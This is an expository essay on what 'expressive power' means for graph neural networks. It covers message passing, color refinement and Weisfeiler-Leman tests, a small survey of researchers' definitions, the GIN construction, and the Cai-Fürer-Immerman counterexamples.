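# What "expressive power" means for graph neural networks

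## Graphs, message passing and color refinement

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and edges that join some pairs of them. Kostylev gives two typical uses in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks*. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and the model might predict whether the substance is toxic. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and the model might score how relevant each paper is to a particular reader.

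Since the late 2010s, much of the theory of graph neural networks concerns what these models can do in principle, rather than how well they train. Researchers use "expressive power" for several different properties. It can mean the ability to give different outputs for different graphs, to approximate a target function, to compute a function exactly on graphs of every size, or to keep similar graphs close together. A theorem about one of these properties may not hold for another. The definitions all build on graphs, message-passing networks, and color refinement, a simple procedure that chemists and graph theorists used decades before anyone trained a neural network on a graph.

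### Graphs and the numbering of nodes

A graph $G=(V,E)$ has a node set $V$ and an edge set $E$. Each node $v$ has a feature vector $x_v$, a list of real numbers that describes it. For an atom, the list might encode the chemical element. Edges have no direction, no edge joins a node to itself, and no pair of nodes has more than one edge. Kostylev adopts these restrictions mostly for simplicity, and many of the results hold without them. When nothing is known about the nodes, every node gets the same feature vector. Many of the standard examples use this case because the pattern of edges is then the only information the network has.

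Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their nodes. More exactly, an isomorphism from $G$ to $H$ is a one-to-one matching $\pi$ of the nodes of $G$ with the nodes of $H$, such that $u$ and $v$ share an edge in $G$ exactly when $\pi(u)$ and $\pi(v)$ share one in $H$. For learning, *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023) also requires the matching to preserve node features, so that $x_v = x_{\pi(v)}$ for every node $v$ of $G$. For example, a three-node path with an end node marked is not isomorphic to one with the middle node marked, although the edges are the same.

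A computer has to store a graph's nodes in some order, usually in an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge. The order is arbitrary but the table depends on it, so a cycle of six nodes has 60 different adjacency matrices. An ordinary neural network that reads the table's entries in sequence receives 60 different inputs for the same cycle, and its construction doesn't guarantee that it gives the same answer for all of them. One could try to train it to do so, but Kostylev warns that the extra effort is sometimes prohibitive. Ordinary networks also accept only inputs of one fixed size and need many weights. For a grid of 250 by 250 nodes with a single number at each node, connecting the input to a first layer of 500 neurons already takes 31,250,000 weights.

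Graph learning therefore builds this consistency into the model. A function $f$ on graphs is *invariant* if $f(G)=f(H)$ whenever $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic. A function that gives an output at each node is *equivariant* if renumbering the nodes permutes the outputs in the same way. An invariant network gives isomorphic graphs the same output, as it should, but networks differ in how many pairs of non-isomorphic graphs they fail to separate.

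### Message passing

The most common way to guarantee invariance is message passing. Every node starts with its feature vector, $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$, and in each layer it computes a new vector from its own current vector and those of its neighbors. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, layer $t$ computes

$$h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{COMBINE}^{(t)}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u\in N(v)\}\!\}\big)\Big),$$

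where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbors of $v$. The double braces denote a multiset, a collection without order in which the same element may occur several times. Repetition matters here because two neighbors can easily have identical vectors. AGGREGATE turns the multiset into a single vector, and COMBINE merges that vector with the node's own.

If the task concerns single nodes, the vectors after the last layer $L$ are the output, perhaps after one more function. If the task concerns the whole graph, a *readout* turns all the node vectors into one:

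$$h_G=\mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{h_v^{(L)} : v\in V\}\!\}\big).$$

Summing the vectors is a simple choice of readout.

These formulas do not use the nodes' numbers. Each function acts on a multiset, so the order of the neighbors does not affect the result, and every node in a layer uses the same functions with the same weights. This sharing also lets one trained network run on graphs of any size. After $t$ layers a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within $t$ steps of it.

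The formulas leave AGGREGATE and COMBINE open, and particular networks fill them in differently. One of the plainest choices, which Kostylev uses as a first example, adds up the neighbors:

$$h_v^{(t)}=\sigma\Big(A\,h_v^{(t-1)}+C\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t-1)}+b\Big).$$

The matrices $A$ and $C$ and the vector $b$ hold the trained weights, which may differ from layer to layer. The fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Graph Convolutional Networks take the mean over a node and its neighbors instead of a sum, and a version of GraphSAGE takes the largest value in each coordinate.

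An *architecture* is a family of networks with the same form of layer, such as all networks built from the sum layer above. An *instance* is one member of the family, with fixed depth (the number of layers), width (the length of the node vectors) and weights. Writers often call either one "a GNN", as Kostylev remarks, and they disagree about whether depth and width belong to the architecture.

### Color refinement

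Color refinement is a fast way to check whether two graphs could be isomorphic, and it is much older than graph neural networks. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (2026) traces it to a method that Morgan published in 1965 for encoding chemical structures. Others have reinvented it several times since, and it is also called the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL.

Give every node a starting color that stands for its features, so that nodes with equal features get equal colors. Then repeat one step. Each node takes a new color determined by its old color and the multiset of its neighbors' old colors:

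$$c_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{HASH}\big(c_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\{c_u^{(t-1)} : u\in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

HASH is any function that is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Two nodes keep a common color only if they had the same color before and the same number of neighbors of each color. The classes of equally colored nodes can split from round to round but never merge, so on a graph with $n$ nodes the process settles in fewer than $n$ rounds. To compare two graphs, run the procedure on both with the same HASH and count how many nodes of each color each graph has. If the counts ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If they agree to the end, the graphs may or may not be isomorphic, and the test gives no verdict. (*Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* calls the test sound but not complete and Kostylev calls it complete but not sound. They are describing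 the same one-sided behavior.)

Color refinement distinguishes a four-node path from a four-node star in one round. Both graphs have three edges, and every node has the same features, so all eight nodes start white. In the first round, each node's new color depends only on how many white neighbors it has. The path has two end nodes with one neighbor and two inner nodes with two, while the star has three outer nodes with one neighbor and a center with three. The two graphs therefore end the round with different color counts.

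A network can do the same, but it needs suitable weights. Suppose the sum layer has single numbers as node vectors, every feature is 1, and the layer uses $A=C=1$, $b=0$ and ReLU. After one layer the path has the values 2, 3, 3, 2 and the star has 4, 2, 2, 2. The node values differ, but a readout that sums them gives 10 for both graphs. With $b=-3$ instead, the readout gives 0 for the path and 1 for the star. Keeping $b=0$ and adding a second identical layer also works, with totals of 26 and 28. So one instance of the architecture fails to separate the path from the star, while two others separate them. The claim that the architecture "can" separate them means that *some* instance does.

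Color refinement cannot distinguish a cycle of six nodes from two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, again with equal features, but they are not isomorphic, since the cycle is connected and contains no triangle. All twelve nodes start white, and each has exactly two white neighbors, so they all get the same new color in the first round. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so refinement stops with six nodes of one color in each graph.

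```
  six-cycle              two triangles

   1 --- 2                1         4
  /       \              / \       / \
 6         3            2---3     5---6
  \       /
   5 --- 4
```

The same argument applies to a message-passing network. Suppose all twelve nodes have the same vector $h$ before some layer. Each one then computes $\mathrm{COMBINE}(h,\mathrm{AGGREGATE}(\{\!\{h,h\}\!\}))$, so all twelve have the same vector afterwards. The readout receives six copies of this vector from the cycle and six from the triangles, so its output is the same for both. A change of weights was enough to distinguish the path from the star, but no message-passing network can distinguish the cycle from the triangles, whatever its functions, depth, width or training. This is one case of a general theorem linking such networks to color refinement, which Xu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues proved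 independently.

Color refinement fails on this pair even though counting triangles tells the two graphs apart, since the cycle has none and the other graph has two. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) gives the pair as an example of a wider pattern involving regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbors. Color refinement cannot distinguish two regular graphs that have the same number of nodes and the same number of neighbors per node. Higher-dimensional versions of the test, known as k-WL, color tuples of nodes and do distinguish the cycle from the triangles, but they take more computation.

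Features can also remove the problem. If one node is marked in the six-cycle and one in the two triangles, the color counts still agree after one round, since each graph has one marked node, two plain nodes next to it, and three plain nodes with two plain neighbors. The second round separates the graphs because the marked node's two neighbors are connected to each other in the triangle but not in the six-cycle. Message passing therefore cannot separate the two graphs when all nodes have equal features, but this difficulty may never arise in a dataset with informative node features.

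Color refinement is a common test of a network's expressive power, even though it fails to distinguish some non-isomorphic graphs. The ideal test would be isomorphism itself, but Xu and colleagues explain that they settled for less because a network that gave different outputs to every two non-isomorphic graphs would solve the graph isomorphism problem. No one knows a general algorithm for that problem that runs in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of nodes $n$. The best bound now comes from Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, and its exponent still grows with the logarithm of $n$. Color refinement takes time on the order of $(n+m)\log n$ for a graph with $m$ edges, and *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (2020) reports that all practical isomorphism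 programs use it as a subroutine.

### Three questions under one name

Research on graph neural networks took the phrase "expressive power" from fields that used it in different senses. In the theory of ordinary neural networks, it refers to the functions a network can approximate. Cybenko (1989) and Hornik (1991) proved early versions of the universal approximation theorem. As Grohe states it, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin everywhere on the region, provided that its activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. The hidden layer may have to be enormous. Telling inputs apart is hardly a problem for these networks, because the input is a vector and the network reads all of it.

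Logicians and database theorists ask which properties or queries a language can express. One of Grohe's examples is a formula that holds at a node if at most one of its neighbors has more than ten neighbors with a certain label. A single finite formula like this applies to graphs of every size, whereas the approximation theorem holds only on a bounded region. Research on isomorphism testing added a third question, namely which pairs of graphs a procedure distinguishes.

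All three questions arise for graph neural networks, and papers often switch between them without changing terms. Xu and colleagues measure expressive power by the pairs of graphs that a network can separate, then use Hornik's theorem to argue that their network can realize the functions it needs. In *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers*, De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong (2026) define expressive power as the range of functions that a model can represent, but a paragraph later they compare models by the pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that each can distinguish. They connect the two by noting that a model that gives two graphs the same output cannot represent any function that takes different values on them. Every message-passing network gives the six-cycle and the two triangles the same output when the features are equal, so none of these networks can count triangles.

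## What researchers say they mean by expressive power

Researchers who use "expressive power" in different senses in print might still agree on one when asked directly. In 2023, Subramonian and colleagues asked 18 people who work with graph neural networks what they mean by the term, to find out whether the usual measure, a comparison with color refinement or k-WL, matches it.

### The survey

They posted an online form on Twitter, in Slack workspaces for graph machine learning, and in channels and mailing lists of groups such as Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They also shared it inside a technology company, and asked readers everywhere to pass it on. The form took five to ten minutes, and participants were unpaid. They needed experience either proving results about expressive power or testing graph neural networks on real tasks. Of the 18 participants, 14 had worked on proofs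 and 17 had run tests, so at least 13 had done both. Most were researchers, and few ran deployed systems.

The questions covered only tasks in which a network predicts something about a whole graph, such as a property of a molecule. After some questions about their background, respondents defined expressive power in their own words, then rated how clearly and how consistently the field defines it. Only then did they see a checklist of six statements, with definitions of the technical terms, so the checklist could not shape their own definitions. Other parts of the form could have influenced them, though. The introduction said the project would look into how consistently people conceive of expressive power. The open question invited respondents to consider which properties they would *like* an expressive network to have, so some answers may describe what respondents wanted from a network instead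 of what they meant by the term.

In open answers from 18 people, 13 named the ability to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart and 6 named the ability to approximate functions on graphs, so at least one person named both.

The checklist brought out more disagreement. Ten respondents ticked the statement that similar graphs can be mapped to proportionately similar vectors. Subramonian and colleagues count the other eight as saying that expressive power does not involve this. But respondents were asked to tick every statement that applied, so some of the eight may have rejected the idea while others may have been unsure. The ten ticks are also weaker evidence than ten unprompted mentions, since it is easy to agree to a property that sounds desirable.

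Most respondents agreed that a network's expressive power depends on its architecture. They disagreed about whether it also depends on the instance, the sample space (the graphs, with their labels, on which someone may evaluate the network) or the data distribution (how often each of those graphs turns up). In the earlier example, one instance of the sum layer fails to separate the four-node path from the star, and another succeeds. Someone who thinks that instances matter can say that the two networks differ in expressive power, but someone who thinks that only architecture matters cannot. Similarly, someone who takes the sample space into account can ignore the failure of message passing to separate the six-cycle from the two triangles if neither graph can ever occur as an input.

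The remaining questions asked for ratings. Respondents who did not know the Weisfeiler-Leman test skipped the ones about it.

| What respondents rated | Scale | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| How clearly the field defines expressive power | 1–6 | 4.1 |
| How consistently the field defines it | 1–6 | 3.7 |
| How relevant the common definitions are to real applications | 1–6 | 3.6 |
| How well measures of expressive power predict performance on real applications | 1–6 | 3.4 |
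| How much papers use real applications to motivate those measures | 1–6 | 3.4 |
| How convincing proofs are that compare networks with the test | 1–6 | 4.1 |
| How often the test gives a useful upper limit on accuracy | 1–5 | 3.1 |
| How often the colors from 1-WL suffice to solve common tasks | 1–5 | 3.1 |
| How often trained networks learn vectors that match the test's colors | 1–5 | 3.2 |
| How often networks could learn such vectors | 1–5 | 3.7 |

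A consistency score of 3.7 is close to neutral on a six-point scale, where the midpoint is 3.5, and individual ratings varied a lot (the standard deviation was about 1.3). Respondents found the proofs fairly convincing but were lukewarm about what the results predict. In practice, they gave expressive power a lower priority (4.2 out of 6) than generalization, meaning good performance on graphs outside the training data (5.0), or efficiency and robustness (4.6 each). Fairness (3.2) and privacy (2.7) came last. They said they used expressive power more when designing architectures (4.3) than benchmarks (3.8).

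### What 18 volunteers can show

Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and they defend its size with a calculation. They guess that only some tens of academic theorists work mainly on the expressive power of these networks. For a population of 70, a sample of 18 estimates a percentage to within about 20 points at 95 percent confidence:

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{18}}\,\sqrt{\frac{70-18}{70-1}}\approx 0.20.$$

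The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that the 18 are a random draw from the 70. These respondents chose themselves, and four of them had never worked on a proof about expressive power, so they hardly belong to the population. Gallup, the polling company, points out that volunteer web panels lack the known selection probabilities that the usual error formulas require. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which calls it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for a self-selected sample. Even if we accept the 20-point margin, the result of ten out of 18, or 56 percent, would have a range of 36 to 76 percent. We therefore can't conclude from the survey whether most researchers think that expressive power includes similarity.

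It does support the weaker claim that people with relevant experience use the term in different ways. A few examples are enough to show this, even if they aren't a random sample. I would put little weight on any of the averages.

### The concept and the way people measure it

To make sense of the disagreement, Subramonian and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a concept and the procedure people use to measure it. They take it from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which gives socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers can't observe a person's status directly, so they infer it from things they can observe, most simply income. Someone who objects that income leaves out education may share the researchers' idea of status but think income is a poor measure of it, or they may have a different idea of status. Jacobs and Wallach argue that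 debates that appear to be about mathematical definitions of fairness are often disagreements about what fairness is.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels: a broad concept with many meanings, one explicit definition of it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. They write about evaluating generative AI, but the scheme also fits expressive power. The broad concept is what a network can do in principle. One explicit definition is the set of pairs of graphs that some instance of an architecture separates. The instrument is a proof that compares this set with the pairs that k-WL separates, and the measurement is a statement such as "at most as powerful as 1-WL".

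I think the analogy with socioeconomic status is only partly right, though. Even once status is defined, measurements of it can be wrong because people misreport their income or get paid at odd times. An exact definition of expressive power leaves much less room for error, because a correct proof settles the matter and, as Subramonian and colleagues themselves note, anyone who repeats the comparison gets the same answer. So most of the disagreement has to be about which definition to adopt. For example, a critic who complains that the comparison with k-WL ignores similarity between graphs wants to know about a property other than distinguishing power.

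The same goes for another of their objections, that these comparisons assume ideal weights and often put no limit on depth or width. This objection is serious if "expressive power" means what a trained network does, but it doesn't apply if the term means what some network with that architecture could do.

They propose supplementing the theoretical definitions with one based on benchmarks, under which a network is expressive for a task if it performs well on a benchmark for that task. This would tie the term to something practitioners care about. But it would also make it true by definition that expressive networks perform well, and whether they do is one of the main things people want to find out. A benchmark score also depends on the training procedure and the amount of data, so a low score wouldn't show whether the architecture was incapable of the task or had failed to learn it.

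### How theorists use the term

Theorists who write about the definitions also disagree about the word. Kostylev remarks that the field's terminology has not stabilized and that "expressive power" covers "several related, but essentially different concepts". The four he separates are distinguishing power, approximation power, and two versions of exact computation, uniform and non-uniform expressive power. The two common answers in the survey correspond to distinguishing power and, roughly, approximation power. Kostylev doubts that distinguishing power is adequate for understanding what these networks can do, and he reserves the word "true" for the uniform version of exact computation. His list does not include keeping similar graphs close together, which ten respondents ticked.

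He also warns against assuming that more expressive power, of any kind, is better. A less expressive architecture has more assumptions built in, which the network doesn't have to learn from examples.

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term more strictly. In an earlier version of *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, they define "expressive power" as the functions that a model can compute, and they object to inferring it from distinguishing power alone. One of their examples concerns cut edges, which are edges whose removal disconnects part of a graph. Color refinement cannot always tell a graph that has a cut edge from one that has none. Another group had proposed a network that can, and had credited it with greater expressive power. But that network receives precomputed distances between nodes, including the resistance distance, which is the electrical resistance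 between two nodes if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. The resistance distance between the two ends of a cut edge is 1. For any other edge it is less than 1, because current can also take another route. In a triangle, for example, it is 2/3. The network therefore only has to check whether the distance is 1. Cui and colleagues conclude that the preprocessing did the hard part and that the network was wrongly credited for it.

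In the doctoral thesis *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, Sverdlov (2026) thinks it unlikely that one notion of expressive power is best for every problem, and suggests asking which relation between inputs matters for the task, then designing vectors that preserve it. For example, if the task is to decide whether one set contains another, different sets should get different vectors, and it should also be possible to tell from the vectors which set contains which.

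This seems right to me, but it makes it more important to say which notion of expressive power we mean. "Architecture A is more expressive than architecture B" has no definite meaning until we know which property it refers to.

### Four questions that fix a definition

To make a definition of expressive power exact, we have to answer four questions:

1. What counts as success? It could be different outputs for different graphs, an output within some error of a target value, the exact target value, or distances between outputs that follow the distances between graphs.
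2. Does the choice of network come before or after the inputs? We might allow a new network for every pair of graphs, or one for each limit on graph size, or we might demand a single network for all graphs.
3. Which inputs count? Possible answers include all graphs, all graphs with at most $n$ nodes, and only the graphs that can occur in a given task, perhaps with more weight on the common ones.
4. What stays fixed? Everyone fixes the form of the layer. Some definitions also fix depth, width or weights, and it matters whether the network gets precomputed information such as resistance distances.

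When we choose the weights (question 2) can make a large difference. In the current version of their paper, Cui and colleagues study how large a message-passing network has to be to "simulate" a single round of color refinement. If we may choose the weights after we see the graph, one layer is enough, with messages whose length in bits grows only like $\log n$. If we have to fix the weights in advance, use no randomness, and draw the new colors from a limited list of names, then on some graphs the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes. Nodes in the same situation must get the same new color and nodes in different situations must get different ones, even if they are far apart, so a network with fixed weights may have to carry information across the whole graph. The two results differ mainly in when we choose the weights.

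We can try the questions on a recent definition. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) compares two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ by the rule

$$f_2\preceq f_1\iff \text{for all } G,H:\ f_1(G)=f_1(H)\ \Rightarrow\ f_2(G)=f_2(H).$$

In words, $f_1$ is at least as expressive as $f_2$ if it separates every pair of graphs that $f_2$ separates. Separating two graphs means giving them different outputs, and the definition covers all graphs. The other two answers depend on whether $f_1$ and $f_2$ are instances or architectures, and the definition calls them "GNNs", which can mean either.

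If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are instances, they could be the two one-layer networks from the path-and-star example, with $b=0$ and $b=-3$. Only the network with $b=-3$ separates the path from the star, but it gives 0 for both a three-node path and a triangle, while the network with $b=0$ gives 7 and 9. So neither network is at least as expressive as the other. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are architectures, $f_1(G)=f_1(H)$ has to mean that *every* instance gives $G$ and $H$ the same output. The two networks are then instances of a single architecture, which separates both pairs, so there are no longer two things to compare.

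## Distinguishing non-isomorphic graphs

The rule at the end of the last section becomes exact once its two symbols stand for architectures. Treat an architecture $\mathcal A$ as a set of instances, and write

$$G\sim_{\mathcal A}H\iff N(G)=N(H)\ \text{ for every instance } N\in\mathcal A.$$

So $G\sim_{\mathcal A}H$ means that no instance separates $G$ from $H$. The distinguishing power of $\mathcal A$ is the set of all pairs for which this relation fails. An architecture $\mathcal B$ is at least as powerful as $\mathcal A$ if it leaves no more pairs together:

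$$\mathcal A\preceq\mathcal B\iff \text{for all } G,H:\ G\sim_{\mathcal B}H\ \Rightarrow\ G\sim_{\mathcal A}H.$$

Kostylev gives the same order for nodes, comparing a node $v$ of $G$ with a node $v'$ of $G'$. Either side of the order may also be a single function, so a whole architecture can be compared with one fixed procedure such as color refinement.

The definition allows a different instance for each pair, so the sum layer counts as distinguishing both pairs in the last section's example, even though neither instance there distinguishes both. Whether one instance could distinguish all pairs is a harder question.

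The order is only partial. Suppose one architecture can compute exactly the functions of the list of node degrees (a node's degree is its number of neighbors), and another can compute exactly the functions of the number of triangles. The degree architecture separates the path from the star, but the triangle architecture does not, because neither graph has a triangle. The triangle architecture separates the six-cycle from the two triangles, but the degree architecture does not, because every node in both graphs has degree two. So neither architecture is at least as powerful as the other.

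### Color refinement as an upper limit

The general theorem behind the six-cycle example gives the distinguishing power of message-passing networks exactly. It comes from Xu and colleagues and from Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, and it has two halves:

1. If color refinement does not distinguish $G$ from $H$, every message-passing network gives them the same output.
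2. If color refinement distinguishes $G$ from $H$, some message-passing network gives them different outputs.

The proof of the first half extends the six-cycle argument to all graphs. It shows by induction that two nodes with the same color after round $t$ have the same vector after layer $t$, whatever the network. This is true at the start because colors stand for features. Suppose it holds for round $t$, and let $u$ and $v$ be nodes, in the same graph or in different ones, that have the same color after round $t+1$. HASH is injective, so $u$ and $v$ already had the same color after round $t$, and their neighbors had the same multiset of colors. By assumption, $u$ and $v$ have equal vectors after layer $t$, and so do neighbors paired by color, which makes the two multisets of neighbor vectors equal. AGGREGATE and COMBINE therefore receive the same inputs at $u$ and $v$ and return the same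 vector at layer $t+1$.

Suppose graphs $G$ and $H$ have the same number of nodes of each color after as many rounds as the network has layers. We can then match their nodes one-to-one so that matched nodes have the same color and hence the same vector. The readout receives the same multiset of vectors from both graphs, so it gives the same output for both.

This argument assumes only that AGGREGATE, COMBINE and READOUT are functions of multisets, so it holds for any weights, width and training procedure. It also matches each layer to one round of color refinement, so a three-layer network cannot distinguish two graphs that look the same after three rounds.

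### Reaching the limit with sums

The second half is easy if the network's functions are injective, because a node's vector then determines its color. If two nodes have equal vectors after layer $t+1$, they had equal vectors and equal multisets of neighbor vectors after layer $t$. By induction, they also had equal colors and equal multisets of neighbor colors after round $t$, so they get equal colors in round $t+1$. If color refinement distinguishes the two graphs after $T$ rounds, a network with $T$ layers and an injective readout therefore gives them different outputs.

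We still need to build injective functions of multisets from operations a neural network can perform. A sum of raw features isn't injective. For example, the multisets $\{\!\{1,1,1,1,1\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,3\}\!\}$ both sum to 5. Xu and colleagues use this pair to show that applying a single layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ before the sum doesn't help. On positive numbers, each output coordinate is a fixed multiple of the input, possibly zero, so the two totals stay equal. A constant term can help, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives totals of 0 and 3.

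A better encoding solves the problem for all multisets up to a given size. Let there be three feature values, $a$, $b$ and $c$, encode them as 1, 10 and 100, and let no node have more than nine neighbors. Then

$$\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}\mapsto 1+1+10=12,\qquad \{\!\{a,b,b\}\!\}\mapsto 1+10+10=21.$$

The multiset can be read from the digits, so 12 means two $a$'s and one $b$. The limit of nine neighbors is needed because ten $a$'s would sum to 10, the code for a single $b$. A larger base allows more neighbors. The encoding works with a sum but not with a mean or a maximum, which lose the number of repetitions.

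The node's own vector has to go in as well, and it must not get mixed up with the neighbors. Grohe handles this by counting every neighbor twice. A node with value $b$ and neighbors $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ gets $10+2\cdot 12=34$. The digit for $b$ is odd, so the node itself is a $b$; taking that one away and halving leaves two $a$'s and one $b$. Doubling uses up the digits faster, so in base ten this works for up to four neighbors. On graphs with at most $n$ nodes, base $2n$ is always enough. Xu and colleagues instead multiply the node's own code by $1+\varepsilon$ for an irrational number $\varepsilon$, which gives $22+10\varepsilon$ in the same example. The part with $\varepsilon$ identifies the node and the rest identifies its neighbors. Their layer is

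$$h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big((1+\varepsilon^{(t)})\,h_v^{(t-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t-1)}\Big),$$

where MLP stands for an ordinary neural network with at least one hidden layer. They call the architecture the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN.

After one layer the results are numbers like 34, which are not powers of ten, so adding them in the next layer could produce collisions again. The MLP prevents this by mapping each possible result to a different power of ten. Such a mapping exists because two finite graphs produce only finitely many results, and an ordinary network can take any prescribed values at finitely many points.

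The path and the star from the first section show why this step is needed. Suppose every node starts with the code 1 and adds twice the sum of its neighbors' codes. The path's nodes get 3, 5, 5, 3 and the star's get 7, 3, 3, 3, and both lists sum to 16. If the MLP then maps 3 to 1, 5 to 10 and 7 to 100, the readout gives $1+10+10+1=22$ for the path and $100+1+1+1=103$ for the star. The digits of 22 and 103 are the color counts after one round of refinement. The path has two nodes of each color, and the star has one center and three leaves.

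Morris and colleagues prove the second half differently. They represent colors by linearly independent vectors, for example $(1,0)$ for $a$ and $(0,1)$ for $b$. A plain sum then counts the neighbors of each color, so $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ becomes $(2,1)$ and $\{\!\{a,b,b\}\!\}$ becomes $(1,2)$. For the next layer, the new colors again need linearly independent vectors, however many there are. The proof produces them with one matrix and one nonlinear function, which together treat the counts as the digits of a number, here 21 and 12, and compare that number with a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 22 and 15, and $+1$ for "above" and $-1$ for "below", 21 becomes $(-1,+1)$ and 12 becomes $(-1,-1)$, which are linearly independent.

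Grohe compares the two proofs. The digit proof is simpler and works for more nonlinear functions, but its numbers may need exponentially many bits and its MLPs may be exponentially large in $n$. The threshold proof gives networks of polynomial size. Both give the same distinguishing power, because the definition does not limit size.

Color refinement and 1-WL are strictly two different algorithms, as *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Relational* (2022) points out in a footnote. In 1-WL, a node also counts the colors of its non-neighbors. The two algorithms distinguish the same pairs of graphs, but 1-WL distinguishes more pairs of nodes. For example, color refinement gives every node of a five-cycle the same color as every node of a six-cycle, since each has two neighbors of the same color at every step, but 1-WL separates them by the number of non-neighbors. Ordinary message passing matches color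 refinement on nodes. To match 1-WL, a network needs a *global readout*, meaning that each layer also gives every node a sum over the whole graph.

### Coloring tuples of nodes

To go beyond this limit, the k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (k-WL) colors ordered $k$-tuples of nodes. A tuple's starting color records which of its entries are equal, which share an edge, and what features they have. In every round, a tuple's new color depends on its old color and on the colors of the tuples formed by replacing one entry with each node of the graph in turn.

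This step has two versions, which differ on the six-cycle and the two triangles. Take $k=2$ and a pair $(u,v)$ of neighbors.

- In the *oblivious* version, the pair collects the colors of all pairs $(w,v)$ in one multiset and the colors of all pairs $(u,w)$ in another. In both graphs each multiset contains one pair of equal nodes, two pairs of neighbors and three pairs of non-neighbors. The pairs $(u,v)$ therefore get the same color in both graphs, and further rounds change nothing.
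- In the *folklore* version, the pair collects the colors of $(w,v)$ and $(u,w)$ together for each $w$. In a triangle, the third node is a neighbor of both $u$ and $v$, so the combination "neighbor, neighbor" occurs once. In the six-cycle it never occurs. One round separates the graphs.

The oblivious version loses the information that the same $w$ was a neighbor of both nodes, but Grohe proves that on $(k+1)$-tuples it separates exactly the same pairs of graphs as the folklore version does on $k$-tuples. The larger tuples take more memory. On a graph with 100 nodes, the oblivious version stores a million colors for triples, while the folklore version stores 10,000 for pairs.

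Both versions are called k-WL. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Relational* notes that the graph-learning community usually means the oblivious one, and *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) mostly explains the difference. Grohe co-wrote *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, which uses the oblivious numbering, but his own survey uses the folklore one. In the oblivious numbering, 2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL, and 3-WL is the first real improvement. From here on, "k-WL" means the oblivious version for $k\ge 2$, and 1-WL means color refinement.

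Morris and colleagues built $k$-GNNs on the same idea. These networks pass messages between sets of $k$ nodes, where two sets are neighbors if they differ in exactly one node. They use sets instead of tuples to save memory, so they match the expressive power of a set-based variant of the test.

### Graphs that defeat each level

Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that, for every $k$, the $k$-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test fails to distinguish some pair of non-isomorphic graphs. A compact version of their construction starts from a complete graph on $k+1$ nodes, in which an edge joins every two nodes.

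Both graphs replace each node of the complete graph with several copies, one for every way of choosing an even number of the node's edges. In the first graph, a copy of $v$ and a copy of $w$ are adjacent when both or neither have the edge $vw$ in their choice. The second graph uses the same rule except on one edge, where copies are adjacent when exactly one of them has that edge in its choice.

For $k=2$ the starting graph is a triangle. Each node has two edges, so it has two copies, one for neither edge and one for both. The ordinary rule connects the copies into two separate triangles, and reversing it on one edge connects them into a six-cycle. These two graphs, which color refinement cannot distinguish, are therefore the smallest case of the construction.

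For $k=3$, the two graphs have 16 nodes each, and both are well known. One is the rook's graph, whose nodes are the squares of a 4-by-4 chessboard, with an edge wherever a rook could move between the two squares. The other is the Shrikhande graph. In both, every node has six neighbors and any two nodes have exactly two neighbors in common. The folklore test on pairs therefore finds the same counts in both graphs, so 3-WL does not separate them. They aren't isomorphic, though, because the rook's graph has eight groups of four mutually adjacent nodes (its rows and columns) and the Shrikhande graph has none.

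The same counting argument works for every $k$. A group of $k+1$ mutually adjacent nodes must contain one copy of each original node, because copies of the same node are never adjacent. Each copy chooses an even number of edges, so the total across the group is even. This is consistent with the ordinary rule, under which each edge is counted twice or not at all. Under the reversed rule, one edge is counted exactly once, which would make the total odd, so no such group can exist.

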